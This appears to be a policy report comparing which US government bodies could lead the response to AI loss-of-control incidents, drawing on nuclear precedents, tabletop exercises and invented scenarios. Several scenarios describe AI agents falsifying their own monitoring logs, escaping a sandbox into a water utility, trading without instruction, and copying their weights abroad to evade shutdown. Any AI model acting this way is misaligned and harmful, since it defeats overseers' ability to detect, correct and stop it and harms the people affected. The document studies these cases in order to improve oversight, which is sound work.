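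In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine a scenario in which a company uses a model to speed up its own AI research and gradually loses control of it. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact. The paper's remedies include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees, inspectors based at the companies, and drills. It also recommends an AI Emergency Response Unit, which would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. The unit would mostly provide warnings, so another body would still have to contain the system. Wasil and colleagues separately urge the government to clarify which department is responsible for what, which creating a new unit wouldn't do by itself.

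Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a stricter plan in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit flaws in real systems. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it does no harm.

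This definition is clever because it covers near-misses without a long list of triggers. If a developer has claimed that its monitoring will catch an agent that leaves its sandbox, one unnoticed escape counts as an incident. But the company writes the claims, and vague claims are hard to weaken, so someone in government would need to read each case critically before the model is released.

The later steps in Ortega's plan include notice within 24 hours and containment coordinated by a government agency. Ortega models them on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The plan doesn't require a new agency, and Ortega says little about who would carry out the containment.

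It also covers only models that developers have released to the public, although Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle cover internal use. Without that extension, it would have missed the research model in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, and probably the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal that year.

### What nuclear emergencies suggest

The Energy Department's nuclear emergency teams are the best model for rapid technical help. The government formed the first one in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. Most members are scientists, engineers and technicians with ordinary jobs at the national laboratories. They train together and travel with their equipment when someone finds a suspicious device or loses radioactive material. The FBI leads the response to a nuclear threat inside the United States, and the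 specialists tell its agents what the device is and how to make it safe.

Nearly all the threats in the early decades were reportedly hoaxes, so a full-time agency would have spent most of those years waiting. Members of the teams return to their laboratories between calls. They keep in practice partly by checking for radiation at presidential inaugurations and big sports events.

A new body for AI incidents could have a few dozen specialists on a rota, drawn from CAISI, the NSA, the national laboratories, universities and research organisations such as METR. Two or three would be on duty at any time. When CISA or a sector regulator thought an AI agent might be involved, it would call them, and they would ask the developer for logs and advise on what to switch off first. The specialists would not lead the response, so CISA could still run a hospital's recovery and a securities regulator could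 still run a broker's.

The American government designs nuclear weapons, so most of the people who understand them already work for it or its contractors. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, which weakens the comparison. An engineer borrowed from a rival company would see the affected developer's most valuable secrets, and borrowing one from the developer itself would mean relying on its own account. The roster would have to depend heavily on the few experts outside the companies, and on agreements that gave them access to models before an emergency.

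### A cabinet-level agency for AI

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, goes much further than the other proposals. It would ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna has also called for a new federal agency, as part of a five-step plan that includes certifying new models.

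Monitoring at every stage would cover incidents inside a laboratory, where existing agencies are weakest. Under this bill, officials might have known about OpenAI's research model before July. But the sponsors' summary doesn't mention an incident team, and an agency could have all these powers without having staff on call around the clock.

Because setting up an agency takes time, the bill would pause advanced AI development until the regulator is running. This is logical, but it makes the work on incidents depend on the most disputed part of the bill. Even if the pause became law, models already in use could still act against instructions while the agency hired its staff.

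### The cost of adding another body

How long a new body takes to set up depends on what it has to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that one proposed federal framework covered a "multi-year build" in single sentences, since it relied on measures of loss of control and certified assessors that didn't exist yet. The reporting law for critical infrastructure passed in March 2022, but CISA still had no final rule in late 2026. By contrast, the emergency team at Carnegie Mellon was working within months, and the Cyber Safety Review Board took nine months. Gathering experts to advise or review is much quicker than writing binding rules for an industry, so a new body could start with advice and review and take on legal powers later.

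In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes first settling the government's role through a bipartisan commission with public and private members. Its precedents include the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, which took about 20 months from creation to report. On that timetable, a commission set up in early 2027 would finish in late 2028. Baird also wants some steps taken immediately, including placing independent reviewers inside companies, so not everything would have to wait for the commission. The commission could help answer the largest question, whether the country needs an AI regulator at all. Congress doesn't need to wait for that answer before giving a government body the power to demand logs after a break-in.

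A more serious objection is that qualified staff are scarce. A new body would probably recruit from CAISI, which has only about 30 people. The NTSB asked for $145 million for fiscal 2026, enough for 445 full-time staff, but the new body would have far fewer cases and could start with perhaps 40 people. Many of them could be accident investigators, lawyers and computer-forensics experts, whom CAISI doesn't need. For the remaining expertise, it could hire organisations that developers already use, such as METR. METR's researchers would then work for the public, with access that OpenAI could not withdraw.

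An investigator is unlikely to run out of work soon. OpenAI alone expected to spend months reviewing its agents' past activity, and the investigator would have near-misses to examine in any quiet periods. An emergency team is more likely to have long gaps between serious calls, which is a good reason to give its members other jobs, as members of the nuclear teams have.

Independence is the main thing a new body could offer that existing agencies can't. CAISI's findings went through the White House, which told CAISI to stop publishing, and Commerce withdrew Anthropic's models based on evidence that outsiders never saw. An essay in War on the Rocks argued that the failure in June was the lack of "any trusted, standardized process" for testing the government's claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. An independent investigator could not have provided that process within hours, but it could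 have examined the evidence afterwards and published a judgment. Officials who expected such a review might have been more careful.

A developer whose AI agent acts against instructions can already choose among CAISI, CISA, the FBI, the NSA, Clayton's task force and the Treasury secretary. A new emergency agency would add to the confusion over who leads the response, unless Congress took that role away from an existing body. A new agency that only investigated incidents would cause much less confusion, because it would have no reason to direct the response. The law can also settle disputes over evidence in advance. For example, under 49 U.S.C. § 1131, the NTSB's accident investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies, though the FBI can take the lead if the crash appears to be a deliberate crime.

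A body that investigates AI incidents would need a rule for preserving evidence in the first hours. Responders may want to delete an agent and rebuild the server at once, while investigators want an untouched copy of both. Protecting people should come first, as it does at a plane crash. But copying logs is much easier than preserving an aircraft, so the law could require developers to save the logs, the instructions and the exact version of the model before they change anything, unless waiting would put somebody in danger.

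## How do the candidates compare on the same incidents?

No candidate could lead well in all four types of incident. CISA is strongest when an agent gets into somebody else's computers, and a sector regulator is strongest in a business it licenses. No body is now well suited to lead when an incident happens inside a laboratory or spreads over several countries. Four invented scenarios show where each body would struggle. They assume American law and staffing as of early December 2026, and a large American developer that is willing to help but careful about what it admits.

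In every scenario the developer has to decide whom to tell, and an incident in October made that choice slightly clearer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that a model in testing was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

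The Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, in charge of designing a process for doing so. No law appears to back the demand, and no finished process seems to be public, so a developer would still have to choose which of several government bodies to contact.

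### Inside a laboratory

This scenario is invented. At 2 am on a Saturday, an AI agent under test rewrites the program that monitors it so that the log shows only routine work. It then gives itself access to another team's files. It touches nothing outside the company. An engineer notices a gap in the log at 8 am.

At that point only the developer knows, and no government body has a way of finding out. By 9 am the engineers have contained the incident by suspending the agent. They then have to decide whether it is serious enough to report. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. They recommended a shared definition. NIST, NSA and CISA have since supplied something close to one, but each company still sets its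 own severity scale.

A conscientious company might call CAISI at noon. If somebody answered and the developer shared its logs, CAISI could perhaps explain the agent's behaviour by Sunday evening. The NSA might help if it had already examined the model. The FBI would have no obvious crime to investigate, CISA would have no victim to help, and no sector regulator licenses the laboratory.

The response would stall on Monday morning, when the developer wants to restart the test. CAISI could advise the developer to wait, but no agency clearly has the power to require it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after taking its compromised software store offline in July, so the response could realistically fail at this point.

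The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran an exercise, described in *Responding to the Unknown*, that centred on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. The FBI and the NSA have much more authority when a foreign government may be involved, so a mistaken suspicion of interference could give them the lead when the real problem was a fault in the model.

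### In a water utility's network

Here the invented agent is working on a hacking exercise. At 6 pm on a Friday it leaves its test environment, gets into a county water utility's office network and looks for passwords there. It copies customer records but does not reach the treatment plant. The utility's only IT employee notices a strange login at 7 am on Saturday.

The victim would probably learn of the incident before the developer did, as Hugging Face did in July. The employee might call the sheriff, a software supplier or CISA. Even if CISA's pending reporting rule had been in force and had covered the utility, the utility would have had 72 hours to report, which would have given it until Tuesday.

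If the employee calls CISA at 9 am, CISA staff can explain how to cut any link between the office and the plant, reset the passwords and save the logs, so the utility could be reasonably safe by lunchtime.

Finding out whose agent it was would take longer. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), hackers' AI tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. A stray test agent would probably leave similar traces, so CISA's staff would have good reason to assume a criminal was behind it.

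The FBI could tell the cloud company on Saturday afternoon to preserve its records, but it might have to wait until Monday for the court order it needed to find out who had rented the machine. CAISI's staff might recognise the model's typical behaviour if somebody showed them the logs. The NSA could not examine the utility's network without permission.

The response would stall once the utility was repaired, leaving the agent free to try another one, unless someone thought to call the main AI developers. In the Hugging Face case, a week passed between the end of the break-in and the call that established whose agents were responsible.

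CISA's rehearsals may not have prepared its staff to make that decision. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency's 2024 exercise covered attacks on AI systems, which participants said would need a different response plan from a typical hack. The water utility was attacked by an AI system, which requires a third kind of plan.

### At a stockbroker

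The third invented agent manages retirement accounts at a mid-sized stockbroker. At 9.31 am on a Tuesday it starts selling clients' bond funds and buying shares in one small company, which nobody asked it to do. At 9.50 an agent running on the same model at another broker starts doing the same.

Software would probably respond first. American exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, so trading might stop before any official knew there was a problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls these safeguards circuit breakers. Companies or regulators set them up in advance, they trip automatically, and they are easy to reset. Nuclear reactors and power grids have them too. A pause would give the broker's staff time to look at what the agent was doing, but it would not correct the agent.

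Suppose they switch it off at 10.05. After hearing from the exchange, the SEC could suspend trading in the share later that day. Its staff would understand the trades, know both brokers and be able to start identifying the clients who had lost money. CISA would have no intruder to remove. The FBI might reasonably suspect market manipulation, because two brokers had bought the same obscure share on the same morning.

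The SEC would run into trouble in the early afternoon, when it needed to know which other brokers used the model. The developer has the customer list, but the SEC doesn't regulate the developer. CAISI has contacts at the developer, but there is no public arrangement for SEC staff to call CAISI. Other brokers might therefore keep running the same agent until the market closed.

### On rented machines in several countries

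In the last invented scenario, an agent copies its weights to rented machines in Virginia, Germany and a country that ignores American requests. It pays with money it earned from online work. The developer shuts down the original on Sunday night, thinking the test is over.

| Time | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Monday, 6 am | The developer discovers that the weights have left |
| 8 am | It rings CAISI, CISA and someone at the White House |
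| Noon | CISA tells cloud companies what traces to look for |
| 6 pm | The Virginia company finds a copy; CISA wants it switched off, but the FBI wants to watch it |
| Tuesday or Wednesday | German authorities reach the host there |
| Thursday | The remaining host has not answered, and the president has to decide whether to use Cyber Command |

The FBI's request on Monday evening to leave the copy in Virginia running is sensible, because that copy might lead investigators to the others. CISA's request to shut it down is also sensible, because the longer the copy runs, the more time it has to copy itself. Neither agency can overrule the other, so the cloud company may have to decide, although it knows the least about the danger.

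Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. Speed matters most then, but under this response much of that period would go to phone calls. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Responders may be able to limit the damage without finding every machine. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. In this case, a bank could freeze the agent's account and companies could cancel its passwords. Copies that nobody had located might then stop running when the rent on their machines went unpaid.

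Officials would also struggle to tell when the incident was over. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that restarts it once news reports suggest the authorities have relaxed. This scenario is speculative, but it explains why the framework separates containing a system from neutralising it, and advises officials to neutralise it before lifting restrictions.

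### What RAND's players wanted to know

RAND has rehearsed a far worse incident involving agents on computers around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Players played the president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

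The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for no known reason.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience.

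The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they thought it would be an act of war and that the United States should prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If a runaway AI had done it, they would urgently need China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so all the groups wanted a faster way to identify who or what was responsible.

They identified some steps worth taking in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected machines and had no detailed plan for doing so. They also wanted specialists who could analyse an AI model quickly. Many pointed out that most such people work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with the laboratories.

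These findings are good evidence for bringing in AI specialists in the first hour, whoever leads. They are much weaker evidence about which agency should lead, because the exercise gave the decisions to a White House committee from the start. Smith and colleagues do not list Homeland Security, CISA's parent, among the departments from which they invited government participants. The scenario was also much more severe than anything that happened in 2026. It is one of nine in a series that had reached 52 runs by October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND.

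*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises, run with AISI and the Canadian AI institute Mila, that tested senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed triggers for declaring a crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks.

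People directed those attacks, so they were not control incidents. But both difficulties would probably be worse in a control incident, because it is harder to establish what kind of event it was and the developer holds even more of the evidence.

### When the lead has to move up

Gruetzemacher's framework adds severity as a factor in deciding who leads. It covers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If control can be regained, responders need a plan to contain the system, neutralise it and recover. If it can't, a response plan is useless, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. For example, engineers could give power stations physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

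None of the known incidents of 2026 came close to either category, and neither do the invented events at the laboratory, the utility and the brokers. But the copies on rented machines could become extremely costly if they multiplied faster than officials found them.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental losses of control, where circuit breakers work best, from adversarial ones, where an AI system is deliberately working against people. Officials should respond to adversarial losses of control with increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The word "adversarial" could cause confusion in an emergency, because NIST, NSA and CISA use "adversarial source" for someone or something that directs an agent to misbehave, while Gruetzemacher applies "adversarial" to the AI system itself. An agent that falsified its own log could be adversarial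 in Gruetzemacher's sense even if it had no instructions to do so.

The framework has three classes of response:

- Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or disrupting networks.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power, and accepts catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

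Each higher class of response needs approval from a more senior level, and Class 2 needs the highest political authority. An agency could therefore lead a Class 0 response, but only the president could realistically lead a Class 2 response. Class 1 is harder to assign, since it could become necessary within hours and no American agency has clear authority to shut down a region of a private company's cloud because an AI system is out of control there.

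The framework is useful for planning who must approve what, but nobody has tested it in a real incident, and by design it does not cover detection and verification. The water utility's responders would probably get stuck at those stages, and RAND's players most wanted help with them.

### The ratings

The table rates how well each candidate would lead the response, which is a harder test than whether it could help. A dagger marks ratings based mainly on what that body, or a similar one, has done in comparable events.

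| Candidate | Inside a laboratory | On a third party's computers | In a regulated sector | On computers no single party controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fair: it can interpret the logs but not demand them | Weak: it has nobody to send to the victim | Weak: it does not know the industry | Weak: it can advise on copies but not remove them |
| CISA | Weak: there is no victim to help | Strong†: it does most of this work after ordinary hacks | Weak: there may be no intruder to remove | Fair: it can alert cloud companies but not give them orders |
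| NSA and Cyber Command | Weak: they have no power over the developer | Weak: they need the victim's consent | Weak: there is usually no foreign target | Fair†: they can reach machines abroad without the owner's help |
| FBI | Weak: there may be no crime | Fair†: it can trace intruders but has delayed helping victims | Weak: its powers fade if nobody intended harm | Fair†: it can get court orders to remove copies in the United States |
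| Super Intelligence Force | Fair: a developer would take its call | Weak: it lacks CISA's contacts with victims | Weak: the regulator already knows the firms | Fair: it has quick access to the president |
| Sector regulator | Weak: no regulator licenses the laboratory | Weak: many victims have no suitable regulator | Strong†: it can restrict a business without proving a crime | Weak: it has no power over the hosts |
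| New emergency body | Fair: Congress could give it access to the logs | Weak: victims would not know to call it | Weak: it would duplicate the regulator | Fair: it could keep specialists on call |

AISI would get about the same ratings as CAISI in a British version of the table, though it has more people available for diagnosis.

The best-supported rating is probably the regulator's in its own sector, because California restricted Waymo's driverless cars within days of their entering a closed freeway. But a response within days could be too slow for some incidents, since Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes. CISA's strong rating rests on a long record with human attackers. The FBI's ratings with a dagger also rest on cases with human attackers, including its removal of hackers' tools from private servers and its delay in releasing the Kaseya key. Cyber Command's rating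 comes from its operation against TrickBot, whose operators soon recovered.

Most of the weak ratings are based on the limits of each body's legal powers, so they are more reliable than guesses, but a new law could change them. The ratings for the Super Intelligence Force and a new emergency body are almost entirely judgement, because the Force has no public record of running a response and the new body does not exist.

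### Three ways of assigning the lead

A government could put one body in charge of every control incident, much as *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* recommends for national security threats. Everyone would know whom to call, and the same body would stay in charge if an incident spread from one place to another.

The stockbroker incident is the hardest test for this approach. Suppose CISA is the single lead and the broker rings it at 9.40. The duty officer cannot suspend trading in a share and may not understand the trades, so he or she rings the SEC, which is already hearing from the exchange. This adds a phone call and could give the broker conflicting instructions while the agent is still trading. If CISA left the matter to the SEC, it would no longer be leading the response.

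A single body might also have too much to do. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become regular. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to such systems. Jackson thinks many of the resulting accidents could be costly without being national catastrophes. If so, sending every one to the same body would overload it with cases that regulators could handle. If accidents will be regular, that is also a reason to settle the arrangement in advance instead of improvising one for each incident.

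The second approach is to give each type of incident its own lead, the body rated best for it in the table. CISA would lead the response for the water utility, the SEC would lead for the brokers, and CAISI might lead for the laboratory. Each lead would know the victims or the technology, and most of the necessary relationships already exist.

This approach works worst for the copies on rented machines. On Sunday night the event looks like a laboratory incident, so CAISI leads. By Monday morning the weights have left the laboratory, and CISA has a better claim to lead. The FBI's contacts matter most once German police are involved, and on Thursday the question moves to Cyber Command. Each new lead needs a briefing and may reverse the last one's decisions. The Medicare email's slow progress through the Australian government suggests how much time such handovers can take. The officials Shamir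 and colleagues describe lost time debating what kind of crisis they faced, and under this approach a government would have to finish that debate before it knew who was in charge. Naming a provisional lead would help, but somebody would still have to decide when to hand over.

The third approach is a standing coordinator that directs specialists. CISA would still repair the utility's network and the SEC would still deal with the brokers, while the coordinator made sure somebody contacted the developer. This approach would do best with the copies, because one office could decide on Monday evening whether to switch off the machine in Virginia or keep watching it. The coordinator would need authority to settle that dispute between CISA and the FBI. If it could only call meetings, which may be all the Super Intelligence Force can do, the dispute would remain unresolved.

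A coordinator would struggle most with the laboratory incident. It would ask CAISI for help on Saturday and might hear by Sunday evening that the test should stay stopped, but on Monday it would find that none of its specialists could enforce that advice. A coordinator without AI expertise might not even see why a falsified log was alarming. Under any of the three arrangements, Congress would need to give an agency the power to order a developer to keep a test stopped.
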